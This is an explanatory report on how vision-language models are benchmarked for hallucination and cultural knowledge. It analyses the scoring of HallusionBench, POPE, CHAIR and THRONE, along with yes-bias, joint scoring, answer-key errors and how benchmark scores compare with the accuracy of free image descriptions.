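# Benchmarks of hallucination and cultural knowledge in vision-language models, and what they show about open-ended answers

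## What these benchmarks test and the forms their questions take

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs to blind users, to read charts and documents, and to answer questions about whatever is in front of a phone camera. Many papers test these models for two weaknesses. The models sometimes report things that are not in the picture, and they often fail to recognise dishes, clothes and rituals from parts of the world that appear little in their training data.

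Researchers measure hallucination and gaps in cultural knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks consist of closed-ended questions, where the tester sets the possible answers in advance, as in yes/no, true/false or multiple choice. But someone who uploads a photograph usually wants an open-ended answer, which the model gives in its own words, as a short phrase or a long description. A model that does well on closed-ended questions may still give poor open-ended answers.

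### From an image to a sentence

Most current models have a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection between them, as Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). A common type of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a square also reflect its surroundings. The connection converts the result into visual tokens, which have the same shape as the units that represent words inside the language model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a small neural network does this by compressing each two-by-two block of the encoder's output into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

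The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and the words so far. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ and visual tokens v, Vo writes this as a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

A model therefore produces a one-word "yes" and a page of description by the same mechanism. In a description, though, each new word depends partly on the words before it, so an object that the model invents in the first sentence can affect what it writes in the fifth.

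### When expectation beats the picture

Developers usually train the language model on huge amounts of text before attaching an encoder to it. This training gives the model language priors, which are assumptions it applies whatever the image shows, such as that dogs have four legs or that pirates carry parrots. *CounterCount* (2026), a benchmark of counting questions, describes how these priors carry over from the language model and can outweigh the visual evidence. They usually help, because most photographs show ordinary things, but they reduce accuracy on unusual ones.

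In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and the leading models of the time failed to notice it. Across seven kinds of altered picture, the models counted correctly 17.05% of the time on average.

Newer models do much better, but the problem persists. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 4,500 questions about rare but possible scenes. Each model answered first without the image, to establish its default answer, and then with it. When the default answer was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeated it 26% of the time after seeing the image, the lowest rate of all; one very small open model did so 72% of the time. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Asked what the boy had written, most of the mainstream models answered 114.

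*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) examines what determines whether a model answers from the picture or from learned associations. Its images include a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, which a model may report as a parrot. Eleven open models favoured the answer in the picture in 64 to 82% of such conflicts, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 90 to 95%. The two ranges are only loosely comparable because the researchers scored the groups differently. They scored the open models by which of two answers each model gave the higher probability. The three commercial models instead wrote their own one-word answers, and the researchers excluded the roughly one in ten that matched neither option.

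Models were more likely to give the answer shown in the picture when the image was clear and when their prior expectations were weak. Heavy blur cut the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol gave that answer from 90% to 76%. In the open models, greying out the object that contradicted the prior expectation usually weakened the correct answer, while greying out an equal area elsewhere had little effect. The models therefore combine evidence from the image with their prior expectations. However, image clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the open models' decisions, so a user has little way to predict which pictures a model will misreport.

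### One wrong answer, two possible causes

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the image or known facts contradict or do not support. A model lacks cultural knowledge when it cannot identify or explain what the image shows. Both problems often occur in the same wrong answer.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of images from the Middle East and North Africa. One photograph shows a khanjar, a traditional dagger, and one of the false statements paired with it describes the weapon as a hunting knife for outdoor survival. If a model asked to name the weapon writes "a hunting knife", it may be able to recognise a khanjar but have defaulted to the kind of knife that appears most often in text. Or it may never have learned what a khanjar looks like, in which case closer attention to the image would not produce the right name.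 These two failures can produce the same answer but need very different remedies. A model that doesn't know the word "khanjar" could also avoid a false statement by answering only "a dagger".

Only further questions can separate the two causes, so Mousi and colleagues use the word hallucination more narrowly. They count accepting a false statement as hallucination only if the model has also accepted the true statement about the same image.

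Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built a longer chain of checks for questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They asked each model whether the image showed the correct subject, and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. If the model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they repeated that question with the subject named. One model mistook Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another case the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong continent as its home.

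Four open models failed to recognize the subject in 9 to 23% of the questions about famous subjects, and lacked the needed fact in about 37%. In a further 14 to 21%, they answered correctly once the question named the subject, so they knew the fact but had failed to recall it from the image. For plants and animals, they lacked the fact in 51 to 64% of the questions. The researchers warn that these shares are rough, because a model can say "yes" to the name of a moth while having only a vague idea of the species.

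### Four formats, from least to most freedom

The khanjar photograph could appear in any of the formats below.

| Format | What the model gets | How testers score it | What guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or true/false | The image and one question, such as "Is this a hunting knife?" | Accuracy: the share of replies that match the answer key | 50% |
| Multiple choice | The image, a question and a list of options, often four | Accuracy | 25% with four options and one right answer |
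| Short written answer | The image and a question, such as "What is this weapon called?" | Comparison with reference answers, by matching words or by a language-model judge | Near zero for random words, more for a good hunch |
| Free description | The image and an instruction, such as "Describe this image" | The share of mentioned objects that are absent, or a language-model judge's rating or count of false claims | No fixed rate |

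The 50% figure for yes/no questions assumes random guessing, but real models can favour one answer. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a marked yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question, in some models, while others leaned towards "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". With one true and two false statements about the khanjar, it would score 33%, while a model that always answers "no" would score 67%.

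The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its distractors, the wrong options. If two of the four options are absurd, a guess between the other two is right half the time. The options also include the right name, so a model that would never produce the word "khanjar" unaided may pick it because the other three fit worse. The model also cannot give a wrong answer that the tester did not think of.

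Short written answers remove that help but are harder to grade. Testers compare the reply with a reference answer, a correct answer written by people. A program that looks for the exact word will reject a correct paraphrase or an unfamiliar spelling. A language-model judge, which grades another model's written answers, can accept both but makes errors of its own. Convenience is a major reason closed formats remain popular. In the moth study, Vo and colleagues first asked open questions about what plant an image showed, but found the replies hard to evaluate and switched to yes/no questions.

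When a model describes an image freely, it even chooses what to describe. CHAIR, an established measure, calculates the proportion of objects mentioned in a description that are not in the image. If the image shows a man with a khanjar, "a man with a dagger" would count as correct, but it doesn't show whether the model knows what a khanjar is. Guessing has no fixed success rate in this format because safe guesses are often true. For example, a model that mentions a sink when describing a kitchen will usually be right.

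### Joint scoring

Joint scoring makes guessing less likely to succeed by giving credit only when a model answers every question in a linked set correctly. If the model answers each of k linked questions correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, it gets them all right with probability p^k. The recognition check with one correct name and three wrong ones uses joint scoring. A model that guesses yes or no at random passes it with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, compared with 50% for a single yes/no question.

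That figure still depends on how the model guesses. When exactly one of four statements is true, a model that answers "true" to all four never gets credit, while one that randomly answers "true" a quarter of the time gets credit for about 10.5% of the groups (0.25 × 0.75³).

Joint scoring also lowers the marks of models that know a good deal. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of single judgements right will get 81% of pairs and about 66% of groups of four entirely right. At 80% accuracy, the figure for groups of four falls to 41%. A steep drop from single to joint scores therefore does not prove that a model's knowledge is shallow. In practice, the answers in a group are seldom independent, because a model that recognises the khanjar will tend to get all the statements about it right. With 90% of single judgements correct, the joint score for groups of four can range from 60%,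 if every error falls in a different group, to 90%, if the errors fill whole groups.

### What a score has to be compared with

Chance is often too low a baseline for judging a model's score. A blind baseline, the score a model reaches without the image, shows how much of the result needs no vision. Ma and colleagues found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks of this kind without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, some came from wording that hinted at the answer, such as a question about what is "unusual" in the picture, and some came from models whose own expectation happened to be the odd answer. The researchers also compared the priors of six models and found less than 80% agreement, so one model's blind baseline is a poor guide to another's.

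In a control pair, the tester asks the same question under two conditions and compares the answers. The tester may ask it with and without the image, or about an original picture and an altered copy. If the alteration changes the correct answer but not the model's, the model probably answered from something other than the picture.

Two further terms, reliability and validity, come from psychological testing. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated or reworded, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, includes in validity whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability being tested. A yes/no test about tables and chairs could be reliable and still be a poor measure of how truthfully a model describes a wedding in Ethiopia.

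Three much-cited benchmarks differ in whether they use images and in how the model answers. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses yes/no questions, most of them about images, many of which were altered by hand. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses only text and presents the same questions about cultures in two forms, as multiple choice and as linked true/false judgements. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, in which the model writes a short answer to a question about an image and a language-model judge compares that answer with reference answers.

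## HallusionBench and its yes/no questions about altered images

HallusionBench tests whether a model changes its answer when the picture is altered. Guan and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, took 165 images from the internet and made 181 altered versions by hand, for a total of 346. They wrote 1,129 questions on subjects ranging from geometry and sport to maps and memes. The correct answer is always "yes" or "no", a form they chose "to keep evaluation simple", according to the benchmark's Hugging Face page (2023).

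### Original images and edited copies

Of the 1,129 questions, 591 have no answer without an image, such as "Are the two yellow lines the same length?" These cover optical illusions, mathematical figures, posters, logos, cartoons and short sequences of video frames. A model could answer the other 538 from memory, as with "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" These go with charts, tables, maps and pictures of text, which may confirm or contradict the model's answer from memory. The researchers ask 178 of the 538 with no image, to find out what that answer is. Across the benchmark, 447 questions come with an original image and 504 with an edited one.

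The researchers edited images in six ways: flipping them, reversing the order of a sequence, masking parts, changing letters or numbers, changing objects, and changing colours. In one edited picture, the digits of π begin 3.1615. In another, a girl replaces one of the monk Xuanzang's three disciples from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. In a cartoon with its frames reversed, Homer Simpson comes out of the bushes instead of disappearing into them.

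Guan and colleagues count 455 control pairs in the benchmark, though a "pair" can include more than two versions of a question. The count matches the total of 277 image-dependent questions, which average just over two versions each, and 178 questions answerable from memory, which average about three: no image, the original image and an edited copy.

### How the answers become scores

The models answer in free text, often with an explanation. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then compares each answer with the reference answer, without access to the image, and marks it correct, incorrect or unclear. Because its marks vary, the researchers run it three times and average the results. This procedure may explain why the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists HallusionBench among the generative benchmarks, even though its questions are closed-ended.

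An unclear answer counts as wrong if the model had an image and as right if it had none. HallusionBench is meant to measure hallucination, not general knowledge, so it does not penalise a model without an image for admitting that it lacks information. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4V was asked, without a chart, whether Hong Kong was the leading importer of gold, silverware and jewellery in 2018. It recommended looking up the trade statistics, which counts as correct. A model that declined every question in the benchmark would score 15.8%.

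Let b(I, q) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly with image I, and 0 otherwise. The three accuracies are then:

- accuracy over all questions = Σ b(I, q) ÷ number of questions asked
- figure accuracy = number of images with b(I, q) = 1 for every question about them ÷ number of images
- question-pair accuracy = number of questions with b(I, q) = 1 for every version of the image ÷ number of distinct questions

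Figure accuracy and question-pair accuracy are both forms of joint scoring. Figure accuracy measures whether the model answers questions about one picture consistently, and question-pair accuracy measures whether it responds correctly to the edit.

In one of the illusions, the two orange circles are the same size in the original image, but the right one is larger in the edited copy.

| Question | Correct answer, original | Correct answer, edited |
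|---|---|---|
| Is the right circle the same size as the left? | Yes | No |
| Is the right circle smaller than the left? | No | No |

A model that always says "yes" gets one of the two answers right on the question in the first row, so its accuracy there is 50% but its question-pair accuracy is zero. It gets both answers wrong on the question in the second row. Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered "yes" all four times. A model that always says "no" gets three of the four answers right, including both answers to the second question. Question-pair accuracy therefore prevents a model from scoring with a fixed answer only when the edit changes the correct answer.

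### Measuring yes-bias

Guan and colleagues add two measures of a model's leaning towards one answer:

- yes-percentage difference = (number of "yes" answers given − number of "yes" answers in the key) ÷ number of questions
- false-positive ratio = number of wrong answers that are "yes" ÷ number of wrong answers

An unbiased model should have a difference near 0 and, according to the researchers, a ratio near 0.5. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of the time, had a difference of 0.27 and a ratio of 0.76 when people graded its answers, while GPT-4V had 0.066 and 0.60.

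A run that chose "yes" or "no" at random had a difference of 0.08. Assuming it said "yes" about half the time, only about 42% of the correct answers are "yes". A model that always said "yes" would then have a difference of about 0.58, and LLaVA-1.5's was nearly half that. Because "yes" is the correct answer less than half the time, an unbiased guesser also makes more wrong "yes" answers than wrong "no" answers. The random run had a ratio of 0.57, close to GPT-4V's 0.60.

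A model that answered "no" to every question would get about 58% of them right. Of the 15 models that Guan and colleagues tested, only GPT-4V clearly did better.

### The decision tree and the map

HallusionBench also sorts a model's errors by cause. A "language hallucination" is an answer that comes from the model's prior assumptions, and a "visual illusion" is a misreading of the image. A decision tree assigns these labels by comparing two answers to the same question.

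One question asks whether Delaware is the farthest north of four US states: Arizona, Oklahoma, North Carolina and Delaware. Without an image the correct answer is "yes". The researchers then show a map on which they have swapped Delaware and Arizona, so that the correct answer becomes "no". GPT-4V answered "yes" both times. The tree leads to a label in four steps:

1. Was the answer without the image correct? Yes.
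2. Was the answer with the image correct? No.
3. Had the researchers edited the image? Yes.
4. Did the model give the same answer both times? Yes, so the failure counts as language hallucination.

If the map had been unedited, the wrong answer at step 2 would have counted as visual illusion, because the model's memory and the map would have matched. An unclear answer about the map would have received the same label. LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" without the map, naming North Carolina as the farthest north, and "yes" with the swapped map. Its two answers were wrong and different from each other, which leads to the label "mixed".

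For questions that need an image, the model first answers with the original picture instead of with no image. HallusionBench classifies a wrong answer at this step as a visual illusion. If the model answers correctly on the original but wrongly on the edited copy, the error is a language hallucination if the model repeated its first answer and a visual illusion if it changed its answer.

### Why the label does not establish the cause

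Step 4 is meant to detect a model that clings to what it knows. With only two possible answers, it cannot do so.

When a model answers correctly about the original image and incorrectly about the edited one, the answer key alone determines how the error is labeled. If the edit reverses the correct answer, say from "yes" to "no", the model must have said "yes" both times, and the error is labeled language hallucination. If the correct answer stays the same, say "no", the model must have switched from "no" to "yes", and the error is labeled visual illusion.

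GPT-4V may have read the swapped names on the map but answered from memory. It may instead have recognised the outline of the United States without making out the names, or it may have been biased towards "yes". The tree gives all three failures the same label, although a sharper visual encoder would help only if the model had failed to make out the names.

The models' explanations sometimes reveal differences that their yes/no answers hide. GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both answered "yes" when asked whether three disciples accompany Xuanzang in the edited picture. GPT-4V listed the three disciples from the novel by name and did not mention the girl, so its reply doesn't show whether it detected the change. LLaVA-1.5 described the disciples as "a girl and two men", so it had evidently detected the change but still gave the answer that fits the familiar story.

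The tree can also make the opposite mistake. LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether three curves in an illusion had the same diameter. It said "no" for both the original image, where that was wrong, and the edited copy, where it was right. For the edited copy, it explained that the illusion makes circles of different sizes look equal. This sounds like a false belief about the illusion, which would make the failure a language prior. But the tree labels it a visual illusion because the model was wrong about the original image.

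Guan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they discuss a medal table from the 2008 Olympics, in which they had reduced China's gold medals to 23. GPT-4V said China had 36, the number in the row for the United States. They write that the benchmark's decision tree could detect only a visual illusion, and that the replies gave more information about the failure.

The researchers classified 22% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucinations, 46% as visual illusions and 32% as mixed. These categories describe patterns of answers, so the percentages don't show how often each cause produced a failure. To separate the causes on the map, a tester could first ask which name appears where Delaware normally is. If a model reads "Arizona" there but still says Delaware is the farthest north, its memory has overridden the map.

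### The results of 2023 and 2024

The table gives seven rows from the paper's longer list of main results, in percent. GPT-4 graded every row except the first, which people graded.

| Model | Question pairs | Figures | Edited images | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, graded by people | 31.42 | 44.22 | 38.37 | 67.58 |
| GPT-4V | 28.79 | 39.88 | 37.67 | 65.28 |
| Claude 3 | 21.76 | 28.61 | 41.40 | 56.86 |
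| BLIP2-T5 | 15.16 | 20.52 | 43.49 | 48.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.55 | 24.86 | 29.77 | 46.94 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.93 | 6.65 | 24.88 | 39.15 |
| Random answers | 15.60 | 18.21 | 39.06 | 45.96 |

The headline result is GPT-4V's 31.42% accuracy on question pairs, based on human grading. GPT-4 graded the other models, so the fairer comparison is the 28.79% that GPT-4V received under the same grading. Human and GPT-4 grading differ by more than four points on figure accuracy, though Guan and colleagues call the difference negligible. Their table also lists Claude 3 at 21.76% on question pairs, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that every model other than GPT-4V scored below 16%.

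Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on pairs than random answers. This may be because they often gave the same answer for both images, which fails every pair in which the edit reverses the correct answer. Random answers differ between the two images half the time, so they pass some pairs by luck. The paper's random baseline is also somewhat lower than expected. Random guessing should pass about 20% of the groups, given their sizes, and get 50% of single questions right, but the run in the paper scored 15.60% and 45.96%. Claude 3 would only just have beaten the expected 20%.

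GPT-4V scored 38.37% on edited images, slightly below the 39.06% for random answers. These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 430, although 504 questions come with an edited image. The researchers therefore probably grouped some questions and required every answer in a group to be right, which would help to explain why guessing earned less than 50%. Out of 430, GPT-4V trailed the random answers by three cases. Its drop from 79.56% on the easy questions, which have no edited image, is more informative. Little of GPT-4V's success with familiar pictures and facts carried over to the altered versions.

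### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use HallusionBench to advertise new models. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* puts the reasoning version of its largest model 1.0 point ahead of GPT-5, 3.0 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. In 2026 the model card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page listed that model at 70.0, GPT-5-mini at 63.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 59.9. A later card (copy hosted by OneThingAI, 2026) lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 69.8 and Google's Gemma4-31B at 67.4.

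Both cards give one number per model, labelled only "HallusionBench". This number is probably an average of the three accuracies. *DreamRealm* (2026), a November paper on reducing hallucination, measured 71.61% over all questions and 54.91% on figures for Qwen3.5-9B. If the 27B model's 70.0 were its accuracy over all questions, it would have done slightly worse than the much smaller 9B model.

The aggregator site Wizwand offers weaker evidence for the same reading. Its *General VQA on HallusionBench avg* lists Qwen2.5-VL at 52.9 and InternVL3.5 at 54.5. *DreamRealm* reports 61.30% over all questions and 38.73% on figures for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, and 70.98% and 45.38% for the 8B version of InternVL3.5. Each of Wizwand's numbers falls between the two *DreamRealm* scores for the corresponding model, as an average would.

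Research papers vary in other ways:

- *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports only accuracy over all questions, the most lenient of the three.
- *Revisit What You See* (2025) uses only the 591 questions that need an image.
- *DreamRealm* uses the 951 questions that come with one, and reports no question-pair accuracy.
- *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) still has GPT-4 grade the answers.

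Comparing the 70.0 on a model card with GPT-4V's 31.42% therefore doesn't show that performance has more than doubled. A closer comparison is between their scores on figures, 54.91% for Qwen3.5-9B and 39.88% for GPT-4V, though the questions and the grading may differ even there. Models have improved, but Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, still got at least one question wrong for about 45% of the images.

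Leaving out the 178 imageless questions also changes what the benchmark measures. Those questions test how a model answers without a chart or map. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a model that misread the swapped map could have placed Delaware correctly from memory.

Some of the progress may come from models having seen the test questions in training. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) groups HallusionBench with other fixed, public benchmarks whose questions may have ended up in training data collected from the web. A model that had learned both versions of a picture, with their answers, could pass the control pair from memory.

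Training on similar material can raise scores too. *DreamRealm* collected a model's own hallucinations, edited the images so that each false answer became true, and trained the model to tell the edited images from the originals. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 71.61% to 80.02% over all questions and from 54.91% to 60.98% on figures. Random edits did not help on HallusionBench, so the improvement depended on edits based on the model's own mistakes.

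### Doubtful answers in the key

As scores rise, errors in the answer key matter more, and some of the examples Guan and colleagues print are doubtful. One question asks whether China is the third largest country by land area, and the reference answer when no image is shown is "yes". GPT-4V answered "no", explaining that China is third by total area and second by land area. The researchers praise this reply as correct and rigorous, although it contradicts their key.

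Another reference answer is out of date. The answer key lists "yes" for the question of whether China has the world's largest population, followed by India and the United States. India overtook China in 2023, so a well-informed model would now lose a point when asked this question without an image.

Graders can also mark a correct "no" as wrong. Asked whether New York is the only US state that borders Lake Huron, LLaVA-1.5 said "no", which matches the key, but added that New York and Michigan both border it, when only Michigan does. The researchers mark the reply incorrect because of the explanation. That is reasonable for the reply as a whole, but a program that checks only the first word would mark it correct, so two teams could report different scores for identical replies. Finding out how often this happens would require checking every question and its grading.

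### What a yes/no question leaves out

Each HallusionBench question supplies the claim to be judged, so the model never has to produce a claim of its own. The wording also usually directs the model to the part of the picture that matters. For example, asking whether two yellow lines are the same length prompts the model to compare them. A user's request to describe the same picture gives no such hint, and the model may report that the lines are equal simply because it recognises a famous illusion.

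A correct "yes" or "no" can also accompany a false statement. In one edited picture, the right grey box is smaller than the left. Asked whether it was larger, GPT-4V correctly said "no" but then wrote that the boxes appeared to be the same size. LLaVA-1.5 was asked, without a chart, whether British exports of bread and cakes peaked in 2010. It called this unlikely and cited export and import figures in billions of pounds. The researchers consider this answer correct. The yes/no format gives nobody a reason to check the figures, which could be the most damaging part of a written report.

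The training experiments in *DreamRealm* show that performance on HallusionBench and on image descriptions can move in opposite directions. Training Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary, unedited images lowered its HallusionBench accuracy over all questions from 71.61% to 62.15%, but it also lowered the share of its descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object, from 30.33% to 11.00%. Training InternVL3.5-8B on edited images raised its HallusionBench accuracy by about three points, but it also raised the share of descriptions with an absent object from 12.00% to 15.33%. In both cases, a developer who chose the version with the higher HallusionBench score would have picked the one that mentioned absent objects in more of its descriptions.

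## POPE, CHAIR and THRONE, or asking about objects and describing the image

A tester can catch a model inventing objects by asking it whether a particular object is in a picture, or by having it describe the picture and checking which objects it mentions. The two methods can give different results for the same model and picture. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a fruit shop selling bananas. The model correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was an apple in the image, and again when asked about an orange. When asked to describe the image, it placed apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right.

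### CHAIR counts invented objects in a caption

The older method, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), checks descriptions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it when most captioning models wrote one short sentence. CHAIR covers 80 classes of everyday object, which annotators have labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs.

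A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then checks each object against COCO's labels and against captions that people wrote for the same image. It needs both sources because people rarely mention everything in a scene, while the labels use narrow classes such as "dining table". CHAIR has two versions:

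- CHAIR_i = number of invented objects mentioned ÷ number of objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = number of captions with an invented object ÷ number of captions

One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so CHAIR_i is 0.33 and CHAIR_s is 1. Another model's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone, and scored 0 on both. Yet the caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, with 0.87 against 0.54.

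Word matching works less well on the long descriptions that current models write. Kaul and colleagues point out that CHAIR counts a chair when a description mentions a "toilet seat", because "seat" is on its list of synonyms for "chair". In the description of the fruit shop, CHAIR counted "shoppers" as an invented person, although the word appeared only in a remark that the display was inviting to shoppers.

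CHAIR also doesn't penalize a model for leaving objects out. A model that correctly named one object in the whole test and wrote "A natural scene" for every other image would get a perfect score, because the only object it mentioned was in the image.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model invents objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The share of invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the text became about 40% longer. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT.

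### POPE asks six questions about each image

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the description with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. The model answers three questions about objects in the image and three about absent ones, so half of the correct answers are "yes". The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways, each of which gives a set of 3,000 questions:

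- **Random:** any three objects that are not in the image.
- **Popular:** the three most common objects in the dataset that are not in the image.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image. For a picture of a laptop, these might include a mouse and a keyboard.

The last two sets test for language priors and similar biases learned from training on images. In the captions of four models, about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO.

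POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR ÷ (P + R). Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about objects in the image that it answers with "yes". A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%.

Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 66.7% and 68.7%, because they answered "yes" at least 95% of the time. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, scored 89.3% on the random set, 83.5% on the popular set and 78.5% on the adversarial set.

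The researchers present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR_i across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, so its F1 would have stayed close to 66.7% under almost any wording. A model with a weaker bias toward "yes" would have been a better test.

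Li and colleagues also checked whether the answers matched the captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that it mentioned in captions, and mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no". MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" for 961 of the 1,034 objects it mentioned, and mentioned 5 of the 1,445 for which it answered "no". This is good evidence that the two methods agree on short captions. But InstructBLIP's captions were about an eighth as long as LLaVA's, and a model that names one or two obvious objects has little opportunity to contradict itself.

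### How THRONE reads a long description

Kaul and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and Amazon, designed THRONE to score long descriptions without matching words. It has five steps:

1. The model receives an image and the request "Describe this image in detail." The request names no object, so it cannot suggest one.
2. A second language model reads the description, without the image, and answers a yes/no question about each object class. For COCO's 5,000 validation images and 80 classes, this makes 400,000 questions.
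3. Three language models from the FLAN-T5 family each answer three wordings of every question, which gives nine votes. One wording asks whether the text "explicitly" mentions the object.
4. If all nine votes agree, the class counts as present or absent in the description. If even one differs, the program labels the class "ignore" and leaves it out of the score for that image.
5. The program compares the remaining labels with COCO's annotations and calculates precision and recall.

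These questions are also closed-ended, but they test what the description claims. The vision-language model never sees them.

Precision here is the share of objects in the description that are in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that are in the description. THRONE combines them with a formula that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a table with a cup, a bowl and a spoon. A model writes that a woman is sitting at a table with a cup of coffee and a laptop, and that a friend could join her.

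| Class | In the image? | "Yes" votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 9 | Correctly mentioned |
| Dining table | Yes | 9 | Correctly mentioned |
| Cup | Yes | 9 | Correctly mentioned |
| Laptop | No | 9 | Invented |
| Bowl | Yes | 0 | Omitted |
| Spoon | Yes | 0 | Omitted |
| Chair | No | 4 | Ignored |

Three of the four objects in the description appear in the image, so precision is 0.75. The description includes three of the five objects in the image, so recall is 0.60. F0.5 is then 0.71.

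If the model had written only "A woman is sitting at a table", its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.40, for an F0.5 of 0.77. This shorter description has a higher F0.5 than the longer one because it includes nothing invented, although its F1 would be lower (0.57 compared with 0.67). "A quiet scene at home" would score zero because its recall is zero.

The example pools the classes for one image. For its main score, THRONE instead calculates precision and recall for each class across all the images, then averages each measure over the classes so that common ones such as "person" do not dominate.

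### How well THRONE's judges agree with people

Kaul and colleagues checked THRONE by hand on 165 descriptions, 15 from each of 11 models. They deliberately included many on which THRONE and CHAIR disagreed. In those cases, THRONE was wrong in 30 of 376 judgements and CHAIR in 111 of 477. After weighting the results by how often the two methods disagree, they estimated error rates of 4.3% for THRONE and 8.8% for CHAIR.

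Most of THRONE's errors came from COCO's class definitions. For example, COCO counts a computer monitor as a "tv", but a language model given a text about a monitor will classify the text as not mentioning a television.

The unanimity rule removes only 2 to 4% of the labels for most models, but these are the doubtful ones, and removing them raises the scores. MiniGPT-4's precision is 79.9% when all nine votes must agree and 73.0% when a simple majority is enough. The choice of rule hardly changes the models' ranking.

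### Better yes/no answers, but not better descriptions

The 11 models were open models from 2023 and 2024, each built on a language model with about seven billion parameters. According to Kaul and colleagues, about a fifth of the objects that even the best model mentioned were not in the image. Of 71 false objects that the researchers checked by hand, 69 were inventions rather than confusions between similar things, such as a squash racket and a tennis racket.

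A model's rank on POPE was a poor guide to its rank on THRONE. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was only 0.2. Two versions of LLaVA show how far the tests can diverge:

| Measure, in percent | LLaVA-1.3 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, F1 | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| THRONE on COCO, precision | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| THRONE on COCO, F0.5 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
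| THRONE on Objects365, F0.5 | 45.9 | 48.4 |

The newer version did much better on the yes/no questions and much worse on the COCO descriptions. A bias toward answering "yes" probably explains part of this. LLaVA-1.3 answered "yes" for 98% of the objects that were present, but also for so many absent ones that only 58% of its "yes" answers were correct. It did not list all those absent objects in its descriptions. Fixing the bias therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's descriptions more accurate.

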